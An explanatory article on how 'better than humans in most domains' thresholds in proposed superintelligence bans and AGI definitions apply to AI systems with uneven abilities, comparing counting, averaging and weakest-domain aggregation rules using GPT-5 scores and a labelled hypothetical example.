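# Applying a "better than humans in most domains" threshold to AI systems with uneven abilities

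## What a "most domains" threshold says, and what uneven ability means

A "most domains" threshold is a rule that takes effect when an AI system matches or exceeds humans in most domains, or in a broad range of them. A domain is any field of ability or work in which one can compare an AI system with people, such as mathematics or persuasion. Some proposals to ban artificial superintelligence, a common name for AI that surpasses people across the board, would apply the ban to any system that meets such a threshold.

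The threshold is hard to apply to AI systems because their abilities do not rise together. A system can outscore most contestants in a mathematics competition and still do worse than the average person on visual puzzles. People are uneven too, but in a familiar way. Someone who can do research mathematics can nearly always learn a new job and carry a box upstairs. "Better than humans in most domains" is easy to understand only because we are used to that pattern. Without it, the phrase may be true on one reading and false on another.

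### The wordings

According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their short summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that meets either of two conditions. The first is that, in "a broad range of domains or tasks", the system can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, or that someone could easily modify it to reach that level. The second is that it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

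Much would depend on how "a broad range" is interpreted. The bill would ban developing or deploying such a system, and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any that exist. People who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Sanders's office has since published the full bill text and a section-by-section summary. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), in The Next Web, describes the first definition as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), from the Associated Press, leaves out domains and describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)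 describes AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains". Even the press release Sanders's office issued on the day of the announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

The differences between these wordings matter, even though reporters abbreviate and no court is bound by a paraphrase or a press release. A system exactly level with people in everything would be a superintelligence under "match or exceed" but not under "beats" or "surpass". "Most" means more than half, so it requires a list of domains with a known length, whereas twenty domains out of a hundred might count as "a broad range" if they were varied enough. "Domains or tasks" doesn't specify which of the two to count. A task can be as small as summarising a letter, so a system could be ahead on a very long list of tasks that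 all fall within one or two domains.

Besides the breadth definition, the bill has criteria that don't require counting domains. Stan reports that it would pause work on systems whose training took 10^25 or more computing operations. Roll Call reports that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

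An earlier draft treaty, whose main provision is a worldwide cap on the computing power that goes into an AI system, has a definition closer to a literal majority: AI that "exceeds human-level performance in most or all domains". Its examples of what the domains might include are all intellectual, among them general problem-solving, social skills, strategic planning and scientific research. The "most or all" clause adds hardly anything, because the treaty would also prohibit human-level AI, defined as human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and a system that exceeds people in most domains would nearly always have crossed that lower line already. In practice, the draft would enforce the ban through a computing limit, initially 10^24 operations, which it acknowledges is an imperfect proxy. Similar proposals exist as a bill in the UK and as a draft treaty from the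 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California.

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets a much higher bar. Its signatories call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". To meet that description, an AI would have to beat even the best humans by a clear margin on almost every cognitive task, not just a majority. Other texts use similarly strong quantifiers. A U.S. Senate bill from 2025, S.2938, would set up a testing programme on the ground that AI is advancing toward "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", and the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* uses "nearly all domains".

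OpenAI's Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles, contains probably the best-known definition that uses "most". It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This covers paid work, including nursing, driving and roofing as well as programming. Unlike the other definitions, it also requires a high degree of autonomy, so a system that needs constant supervision does not qualify, however good its output.

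| Text | How many domains | Which domains | How good, and against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, summary of the Act | "a broad range" | cognitive "domains or tasks" | "match or exceed" humans |
| Draft treaty on a compute cap | "most or all" | unrestricted, with intellectual examples | exceed "human-level performance" |
| Statement on Superintelligence | "essentially all" | cognitive tasks | "significantly outperform all humans" |
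| OpenAI's Charter | "most" | economically valuable work | "outperform humans" |

The last column gives the human comparator, the person or group the system is measured against. Only the Statement specifies one. In the other texts, "humans" could mean average adults, trained professionals or the best specialists alive, and a system may easily beat the first group while losing to the last.

Axios reported that on the day Sanders announced his bill, OpenAI released a new model, Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Whether it qualifies depends on what "most" means in the Charter, what counts as "economically valuable work", and how one treats the things the model does badly.

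### Jaggedness

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. A jagged system is strong in some domains and weak in others, in a pattern that differs from the human one. The idea was around before the word. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning but a great deal for low-level perception. A machine might play checkers well but be unable to find its way across a room. People call this Moravec's paradox.

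Language models were uneven in a way that Moravec would not have guessed. GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). It could pick up complex language tasks from a handful of examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, the oldest use of computers.

The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment on office work, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some of 758 management consultants access to GPT-4 and compared them with consultants who worked without it. On a set of 18 realistic consulting tasks, the consultants with AI finished more of the work, finished it faster and did it better. The researchers had also picked one task that looked comparable but was beyond the model's ability, and there the consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. They called the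 boundary between what the model could and could not do a "jagged technological frontier", and observed that it does not track how hard a task seems to people. This matters for a legal threshold because it limits what can be inferred from a sample of tests. An examiner can test a doctor on a sample of medicine and infer the rest fairly safely, but inferring an AI system's ability in untested domains from its results in tested ones is much less reliable. A verdict about "most domains" therefore needs measurements across most of them.

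Jaggedness may not last. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, expect it to be an enduring feature of AI models. They also give the contrary view that it may belong to one stage of development, and that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself to overcome its weak spots. If weak spots close quickly once a system is advanced enough, triggers at "most domains" and "essentially all" would fire at nearly the same time, and the choice of wording would matter little. If weak spots persist, the two triggers could fire years apart.

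### How DeepMind's researchers measure it

Morris and colleagues propose a way to quantify jaggedness that begins with a list of things to test, and they describe three sources for that list. The first is psychology, where lists of cognitive abilities have some ten to twenty headings, such as reasoning and memory. The second is lists of practical skills, which can be far longer. They cite an American occupational database with 232 work activities and a European one with around 14,000 skills. The third is whatever people use AI for, which shifts from year to year and lags behind what the systems can do. They recommend none of the three for every purpose. Cognitive lists are manageable, but they are based on the human mind, so they may leave out abilities that only machines have. Skill lists are easier for an ordinary reader to interpret, but any short selection from 14,000 entries is somewhat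 arbitrary.

The next step is to choose a human baseline, which in the paper can be either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. The comparison is with groups because individual people are jagged too. A model whose highs and lows match those of the human group counts as smooth.

The z-score for each task *i* is the model's score *x* minus the human average *μ*, divided by the human standard deviation *σ*, which measures how widely people's scores spread around that average. A z-score of +1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average, better than about 84 percent of people if their scores follow a bell curve.

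Some z-scores will be absurdly large, because on some tasks machines are hundreds of times better than people. Where no human can do the task at all there is no spread to divide by, and the score runs off to infinity. So the researchers clip it at a limit *C*, for which they use 3 as an example:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

Anything above +3 becomes +3, and anything below −3 becomes −3. They concede that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a meaningful human level, such as the 99th percentile (a z-score of 2.3) or the 99.9th (3.1). They call the clipped scores, one for each task, a jaggedness profile. This is a kind of capability profile, which is a list of a system's scores, one for each domain.

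Finally they reduce the profile to a single number, the jaggedness index *J*, which is the standard deviation of the model's own clipped scores:

J = √( (1/N) · Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² )

*N* is the number of tasks, and z̄′ is the average of the clipped scores. *J* is 0 when a model is equally far above or below people on every task, and it cannot exceed *C*.

The worked example uses two of Google's own models and two tests. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest with fifteen questions, on which human contestants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or +1.99. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a hidden rule from a few coloured grids. People averaged 64.2 percent with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 41 percent, a z-score of −1.02. Gemini 3 Pro, the next generation,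 improved on both tests, but far more on the puzzles, where it reached 75 percent.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate the method, and the figures should not be used for more than that. With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two scores. The mathematics baseline also comes from contest entrants, whom the paper treats as experts, while the puzzle baseline comes from a more ordinary group of people. If the researchers had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with average adults in mathematics too, its score there would probably have reached the ceiling of 3, raising its *J* from 1.50 to about 2.0 with no change in its answers.

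For anyone drafting a ban, the larger limitation of *J* is that it measures how much a system's abilities vary across tasks, not how strong they are. *J* is 0 whether a system is two standard deviations below people on every task or two above. In the Gemini figures, the older model beat the human average on one task out of two, which is not more than half, and the newer one beat it on both. On this tiny list, the answer to "better than humans in most domains" therefore went from no to yes while *J* fell by 0.6. *J* cannot be the trigger for a ban, and Morris and colleagues do not propose it as one. They suggest that developers and policymakers track it, since a large change may be an early sign of safety problems.

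Deciding whether a model with uneven abilities meets the threshold requires an aggregation rule, a method that reduces many scores to one answer. The average in the table is one such rule, and it is positive for Gemini 2.5 Pro even though the model was clearly worse than people at the puzzles. This rule is compensatory, meaning that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Clipping limits this effect, so the choice of *C* can affect the answer. With *C* at 3, even a very high mathematics score can make up for only a fixed amount of weakness elsewhere, and a higher *C* would let it make up for more.

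### An example system

Real ability profiles are incomplete and change every few months, which makes it hard to tell whether people disagree about the facts or about the rule. The example below therefore uses an invented system with scores in ten domains. Each score is the ratio of the system's performance to that of a typical professional in the domain, so 1.0 means they are equal.

| Domain | Score |
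|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.6 |
| Software | 1.5 |
| Cyber attack | 1.3 |
| Factual knowledge | 1.8 |
| Writing | 1.1 |
| Scientific analysis | 1.2 |
| Persuasion | 1.1 |
| Learning on the job | 0.4 |
| Running long projects | 0.7 |
| Physical work | 0.1 |

The system is strongest in factual knowledge (its peak) and weakest in physical work (its floor), with learning on the job not far above. By a plain count, it is better than humans in seven of the ten domains, so it meets the "most domains" threshold.

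That answer depends on the wording. Seven domains that run from mathematics to persuasion look like "a broad range", so Sanders and Casar's first definition probably covers the system. A definition that requires "essentially all cognitive tasks" excludes it, because even with physical work set aside, the system falls short in two of the remaining nine domains. It is unclear whether the Charter's definition covers it. A system that runs long projects at 0.7 of a professional's level is hard to call highly autonomous, and whether it meets the "most economically valuable work" condition depends on how much of the economy consists of the things it does badly.

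The required margin and the list of domains matter as much. If "significantly outperform" meant a score of at least 1.2, writing and persuasion would no longer count, leaving five domains of ten, which is not more than half. If someone divided physical work into five trades, each with a score of 0.1, the system would be ahead in seven domains of fourteen and would no longer meet the threshold, even though the system itself had not changed.

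The result also depends on the aggregation rule. The average of the ten scores is 1.08, a little better than a professional, and the lowest is 0.1, far worse than one. Neither figure gives any domain more weight than another, but a drafter could weight the domains by wages or by the damage each ability makes possible. Weighting by damage would probably make cyber attack count for much more.

The result also depends on what is measured and who the system is compared with. Against the best living specialists, the system's 1.1 in writing would very likely fall below 1.0, and it might no longer be ahead in most domains. The low score for long projects might reflect the model alone (the trained network) and rise once engineers add scaffolding, the surrounding software that stores notes, calls tools and keeps track of tasks. A drafter who thinks a ban should cover only mental abilities would remove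 physical work from the list, making the count seven out of nine. The scores in the table also leave out cost and speed. A system that runs projects at 0.7 of a professional's level, but overnight and for a hundredth of the price, is arguably not behind at all.

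## Counting every domain equally

The simplest aggregation rule gives every domain the same weight. The example system got its seven out of ten this way, without anyone having to decide whether persuasion matters more than mathematics.

With equal weights, anyone who has the scores can recalculate the total, and no panel of experts has to set the weights first. Equal weights also favour no industry or country, so governments that agree on little else might still accept them. If software counted double, a halt would come sooner for companies that build programming tools than for companies that build robots, and both would lobby over the weight.

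The best argument for counting every domain equally is probably that nobody knows how much each ability matters in a machine. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that weights ten domains equally, partly for this reason. In people, skill at unfamiliar puzzles strongly predicts performance on other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues don't assume that the same holds for AI, so they give puzzle-solving no extra weight.

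The list of domains comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory (CHC), which has shaped most of the major clinical intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it through factor analysis. They gave many people many different tests, looked at which scores rose and fell together, and treated each cluster of scores as an ability. CHC divides broad abilities, such as visual processing, into narrower ones, such as finding a path through a maze.

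CHC is older than the argument over AGI, so it wasn't designed to favour or disfavour a particular system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, considers this an advantage because a system can't pass by excelling on a favourable subset of domains without an open revision of the list. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, contrasts the ten headings with older definitions that vaguely ask for "a wide range" of tasks. The wording in Sanders and Casar's bill, "a broad range", is also vague.

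### The ten-domain test

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Each domain is worth ten points out of 100, and a score of 100 counts as AGI.

| Domain | What earns the ten points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture (2 each) | 8 | 9 |
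| Reading and writing | Letters (1); comprehension, writing, English usage (3 each) | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus (2 each) | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Induction (4); deduction, understanding other minds (2 each); planning, adapting to changed rules (1 each) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Images and video (4); text, sound, mixtures of these (2 each) | 2 | 4 |
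| Long-term memory storage | Linking new facts (4); gist, exact recall (3 each) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas and words fluently (6); not making things up (4) | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Perception (4); generating images and video (3); visual reasoning (2); scanning (1) | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribing speech (4); speaking (3); speech sounds, rhythm, music (1 each) | 0 | 6 |
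| Speed | Ten simple timed tasks (1 each) | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Most points depend on reaching a fixed score. In science, a system earns one point for a top mark on an Advanced Placement exam (a college-level exam for American high-school students) in physics, chemistry or biology. Top marks in two of the subjects earn both points, and the third adds nothing. The researchers test induction with their own private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, grids of shapes with one piece missing, which they present both as pictures and in words. In each form, a system earns one point if it reaches the 50th percentile of people, or two if it reaches the 90th.

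The memory storage tests have stricter conditions. An examiner might give the system a phone number or a short story, wait until it has had 48 hours' worth of other experience, and then ask about it in a new session with external tools switched off. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. To earn the four points for not making things up, a system must give invented answers to fewer than 5 percent of the short factual questions in a benchmark called SimpleQA. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 did so on more than 30 percent. Adam Khoja also co-wrote the test that awards these points.

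The paper describes tasks rather than supplying a fixed set of questions, so that people can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes the test hard to game and slow to go out of date, but two graders can reach different totals for the same system. That would be a serious defect if the total triggered legal consequences.

The total is the arithmetic mean of the ten domain scores. For GPT-5 that is (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3) / 10, or 5.7 out of ten (57 percent). Khoja and Hiscott's article of 22 October 2025 and the paper's December 2025 revision both give 57 percent. Some accounts give 58, including the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms*, published when the paper was new. GPT-4 scores 27 percent in all of these sources.

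Nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, the test's website, maintained by Hendrycks and colleagues, still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, gives the same two scores. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its 57 percent is a poor guide to current systems. In October 2025, Khoja forecast a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

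### Three rules that are easy to confuse

"Equal weights" can mean at least three different calculations, and on the example system they disagree.

One measure is the share of domains the system passes, meaning those in which it at least matches the human comparator. The example system passes seven of ten, which is more than half. The size of each win or loss makes no difference, so a score of 1.01 counts the same as 1.8, and 0.99 counts the same as 0.1.

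Another method is to take the mean of the raw scores, which is 1.08 for the example system, just above human level. This puts no limit on how much one high score can raise the result. A system that scored 0.5 in nine domains and 6.0 in the tenth would have a mean of 1.05, so it would pass despite being half as good as a professional in nearly every domain. Computers are often thousands of times better than people at narrow tasks like arithmetic, and a single score of that size would be enough for a system to pass.

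The mean of capped scores avoids this by treating any score above 1.0 as 1.0. Seven of the example system's domains then contribute 1.0 each and the other three contribute 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1, for a mean of 0.82. This is below human level, so the system fails.

Hendrycks and colleagues cap the score for each domain, so GPT-5 gets ten for mathematics and so does a model that wins olympiad gold medals. This is sensible for a definition of human-level AI but awkward for a ban on superhuman AI, because a mean capped at 1.0 can't separate a system that equals people from one that is far beyond them. It could serve for "match or exceed", the phrase in the Sanders and Casar summary, but not for "significantly outperform". A drafter could set the cap higher, as Morris and colleagues do when they clip at three standard deviations, but then the result can depend on the cap chosen. The example system fails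 with any cap below about 1.37 and passes with any cap above it.

If the bar for a capped mean is 1.0, a system reaches it only by being at human level in every domain, so the weights don't matter. Equal weighting makes a difference only when the bar is lower, as with Khoja's 95 percent, which a system could reach while missing half the points in one domain. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90 percent overall with a zero for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total.

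GPT-5's 57 percent is a share of points, though it is easily misread as a share of domains. GPT-5 earned full marks in two of the ten domains and more than half marks in five, neither of which is a majority. But nearly all the points come from small pass-or-fail tests within the domains, so the total is close to a count of passed tests, and GPT-5 passed tests worth more than half the points. Sanders and Casar's wording, "domains or tasks", allows either count. A "most" rule would have covered GPT-5 if applied to the points, but not if applied to the ten domains.

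### How the list decides the result

The main objection to equal weights is that they aren't really neutral, because whoever divides the domains decides how much each kind of ability counts. Suppose a drafter groups mathematics, software and cyber attack as technical work, and factual knowledge and writing as language, because each group seems to be one kind of ability. The drafter also splits physical work into three trades, because it covers jobs as different as plumbing, driving and nursing. Of the nine domains on the new list, the example system is ahead in technical work, language, scientific analysis and persuasion, and behind in the other five.

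| Rule | The system passes with | Original ten domains | Regrouped nine domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of domains passed | more than half | 7 of 10, passes | 4 of 9, fails |
| Mean of raw scores | 1.0 or more | 1.08, passes | 0.74, fails |
| Mean of capped scores | 1.0 or more | 0.82, fails | 0.60, fails |

Each merged domain gets the average score of its parts. Both columns describe the same system, and both lists of domains are reasonable. Only the capped mean gives the same verdict for both lists, because a bar of 1.0 amounts to requiring human level in every domain.

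Splitting domains can remove a majority or create one. If a system passes *p* domains and fails *f*, dividing one failed domain into *k* equally weak parts removes its majority once *k* reaches *p* − *f* + 1, which is five for the example system. A drafter who wanted the opposite result could divide software into databases, websites and games. Unless the law fixes the list of domains, equal weighting does very little to stop a drafter from getting a preferred answer.

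Giving every heading in a list equal weight also produces unequal weights among the items under those headings. In Hendrycks and colleagues' test, planning is worth one point, as much as reacting quickly to a single signal. Transcribing speech is worth four points, as much as not making things up. These ratios mostly follow from how many items share a heading, so nobody has to defend them as judgments of importance, but they still affect the total.

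### Borrowing a list from psychology

One reply is to use a list of domains that somebody else drew up for another purpose. CHC is the obvious candidate, and using it rules out the crudest kind of manipulation, in which a drafter picks the domains after seeing a system's scores. But it still leaves many choices open. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes the origin of the theory, which had nothing to do with AI, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify the results.

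Hendrycks and colleagues also had to choose which parts of CHC theory to use. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, count sixteen broad abilities in a standard CHC table and find that the ten-domain test leaves out six physical or sensory ones. Hendrycks and colleagues left these out deliberately, because the test is meant to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". If a drafter added the six back at ten points each, and GPT-5 scored zero on them because it has no body, its total would be 57 points out of 160, or 36 percent.

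*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), by contrast, has only four cognitive headings: quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. It also takes its domains from CHC and averages them with equal weights, but it measures memory and speed separately. Applying those four headings to the marks in Hendrycks and colleagues' table gives GPT-5 scores of 10 for mathematics, 7 for reasoning, 4 for vision and 10 for reading and writing, a total of 31 out of 40, or 78 percent. GPT-4 drops slightly, to 25 percent. These conversions are rough because the two frameworks use different tests. Still, GPT-5's score ranges from 36 to 78 percent across lists that all draw on CHC, which makes it hard to argue that the theory settles the choice of domains.

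Experts who start from human cognition don't all end up with CHC either. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, also has ten headings, but they are quite different: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. It has no headings for mathematics, reading and writing, or general knowledge, which together supplied 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. Social skills, which Hendrycks and colleagues spread over several domains, get their own heading. The list leaves out speed, partly because speed depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. Burnell and colleagues present their list as a starting point, and they report a profile of percentiles with no overall total.

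Taking the domains from a list in psychology can stop people from changing them to suit a result, but it can't establish that they are the right domains. Some writers conclude that no list could establish this.

### Borrowing a list from a labour ministry

The other source is official descriptions of work. The two long lists of practical skills that Morris and colleagues consider are O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and ESCO, the European Commission's classification of skills and jobs. Neither was written to judge AI, and civil servants, not AI companies or their critics, keep both up to date.

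In a long list of tasks, unlike a ten-item list, no single entry matters much, and examiners can draw entries at random instead of choosing them. With 400 randomly drawn tasks, the share that a system passes would be accurate to within about five percentage points. That is enough to conclude that a system passing 70 percent of the sample would pass most of the full list, but not enough for a system passing 52 percent.

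But random sampling only removes the examiner's choices. The number of entries for each kind of work still determines its weight, and civil servants chose those entries. O\*NET also rates occupations on 52 human abilities, of which only 21 are cognitive. The rest concern the senses, strength and movement. A system that beat people at every cognitive ability would still need six more for a majority, so whether it was "better than humans in most abilities" could depend on things like night vision and sensitivity to glare. O\*NET includes these abilities because it has to describe the work of firefighters and pilots as well as accountants, but an unweighted count of its entries doesn't measure what people drafting a ban want to know.

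A plain count also gives a task done by a few thousand people the same weight as one done by millions, and it leaves out anything that no employer pays for. If the aim is to measure how much human work a system could take over, the entries need weights. Official lists are probably a better basis for a weighted rule than for an equal one.

### Whether human categories fit machines

Even a perfect classification of human abilities might not suit AI. Factor analysis identifies abilities from how people differ from one another. Memory and reasoning count as separate abilities because some people are better at one than the other, and the various tests of memory belong together because people who do well on one tend to do well on the rest. AI systems may not vary along the same lines. How abilities are divided into domains matters more for AI than for people, because people's scores on mental tests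 mostly rise and fall together, so different weights give similar totals for people but not for a system with uneven abilities.

There is some evidence that the human pattern roughly carries over to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues cite 2024 work by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many AI capabilities are highly correlated with the amount of computing used in training. Models trained with more computing tend to be better at many things at once, which looks a little like general intelligence in people. This is a reason to expect something general in machines, but it doesn't support any particular division into ten domains.

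GPT-5's scores suggest that the main division in its abilities is between text and everything else, and that this division appears within each of the human categories of reasoning, memory and speed. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's puzzles when given a description in words than when given the picture. They also report that GPT-5's working memory is at least comparable to a person's for text but much weaker for images and sound, and that the model is far faster than people at reading, writing and arithmetic but slower at some visual and auditory tasks.

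Equal weighting counts the same weakness several times. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 lost, 16 were in vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that involve images or sound. It probably lost two more on puzzles in picture form, and several of the seven points it lost for speed were due to slow handling of images and sound. These losses are spread across five domains but may largely come from one problem, and a single improvement in perception could raise the total by about twenty points. The inability to remember anything from one session to the next, which Khoja and Hiscott consider the hardest gap to close, accounts for only ten points.

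One could instead build the list from AI systems' own scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) takes a step toward this by applying the methods of human intelligence testing to 39 models and 14 benchmarks. But 39 models is a small sample compared with the century of test data behind CHC, and developers change how they train models from year to year, so the factors might change too. A ban based on such a list would need a new list every few years, and whoever drew it up would already know how the current systems score.

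## Letting the weakest domains decide

Publishing the whole profile beside the total, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, makes a severe weakness visible but leaves the total unchanged. A stricter approach is to change the total so that a system counts as general only if it has no severe weakness in any essential ability. Under this rule, strong mathematical ability could not make up for forgetting everything overnight.

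In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues for letting the weakest domains decide. He wants to measure "coherent sufficiency", or consistently high competence across all essential abilities, mainly because human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs durable long-term memory. He also points to engineering, where the weakest component can limit a whole system. The argument from human abilities is less convincing for machines. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories but got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so those abilities evidently didn't depend on the missing one. These scores don't settle whether weak spots limit what a system can do in the world.

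Morris and colleagues come to a similar position from their work on jaggedness. They describe AGI as a floor of general capability with spikes rising above it, and they measure progress toward AGI by the height of the floor. The steps in that progress come from Levels of AGI, a framework Google DeepMind presented in 2023. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes a Competent system as performing at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system at the 90th and a Virtuoso system at the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone.

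However, the framework requires this only "across most tasks", so a system can fall short on some tasks and still qualify. This is closer to counting the domains a system passes than to judging it by its weakest one. The example system, ahead in seven domains of ten, might well qualify as Competent. But *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that general systems in the framework also perform metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills, and learning on the job is the example system's weakest mental ability.

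Burnell and colleagues read their profiles more strictly. They say a system that scores below the human median in even one of their ten faculties has significant weaknesses, and they expect it to struggle in at least some real situations. The next level requires beating the median in all ten, and the level after that requires reaching the 99th percentile in all ten. The human sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education.

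A rule that requires an AI system to match the median human in every domain sets a standard that most people would fail. If there were ten domains and people's abilities in them were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. People's abilities are correlated, which raises the share, but not to half. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, one person in eleven would pass.

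### One formula for floors, averages and peaks

The generalized mean is a formula that covers the average, the minimum and everything in between:

M(p) = ( (1/n) · Σ sᵢᵖ )^(1/p)

Here *n* is the number of domains and *sᵢ* is the score in domain *i*. The formula raises every score to the power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to 1/*p*. With *p* = 1, the result is the ordinary average. With *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean. Raising a score to −1 gives its reciprocal, so 0.1 becomes 10 while 1.6 becomes 0.63, and the weak domain dominates the average.

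At *p* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but the result approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores, as *p* approaches 0. The result approaches the lowest score as *p* goes to minus infinity and the highest as *p* goes to plus infinity. It rises with *p* unless all the scores are equal. The exponent therefore sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses, and Fourati calls it the compensability exponent.

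| *p* | Rule | Example system, ten domains | Without physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| 1 | Average | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| +∞ | Maximum | 1.80 | 1.80 |

With all ten domains, the example system reaches human level (1.0) for any *p* above about 0.55 and misses it for any lower value. It is hard to justify choosing 0.5 over 0.6. Under the geometric mean, the system fails with all ten domains but passes if physical work is dropped, so a stricter rule doesn't end the argument over which domains belong on the list.

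If the scores are speeds relative to a professional's, the harmonic mean is the system's overall speed on a project that needs equal professional time in each domain. If a project needs one day of a professional's work in each of the ten domains, the system would take 19.2 days, ten of them on physical work, so its overall speed would be 0.52 of a professional's. With ten domains, a single score of 0.1 keeps the harmonic mean below 1.0 however high the other nine scores are.

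The geometric mean is less strict. If the system's cyber attack score rose from 1.3 to 5.7, its geometric mean would reach 1.0 even with physical work still at 0.1. Anyone who thinks a severe weakness should disqualify a system needs a stricter rule.

### GPT-5 under stricter rules

Fourati applied the formula to the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Averaged over *p* from −1 to 1 |
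|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 doesn't mean much. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so GPT-5's zero for storing memories should make its mean exactly 0. Fourati avoids this by raising any score below one millionth to one millionth. He describes this constant as a minimal detectable competence, but it isn't based on any measurement.

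The choice of constant greatly affects the result. Taking the tenth root of one millionth multiplies the result by about 0.25, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16. With one thousandth, the multiplier would be about 0.50 and the score 31, and with one billionth the score would be 8. The units also matter. Fourati's formula takes scores from 0 to 100, but it gives 16 only if the scores are fractions of 1. On the 0 to 100 scale, the same constant gives about 10. Fourati's use of 58 instead of 57 as the starting total has little effect by comparison.

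Fourati also applied geometric means inside each domain. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70 percent to 19 because it scored zero on adapting to changed rules, a skill that accounts for a tenth of the domain's points. He takes this to mean that the original domain scores are inflated. It could equally mean that the rule gets harsher as abilities are divided more finely, since almost any system or person will fail at something on a long enough list of small abilities.

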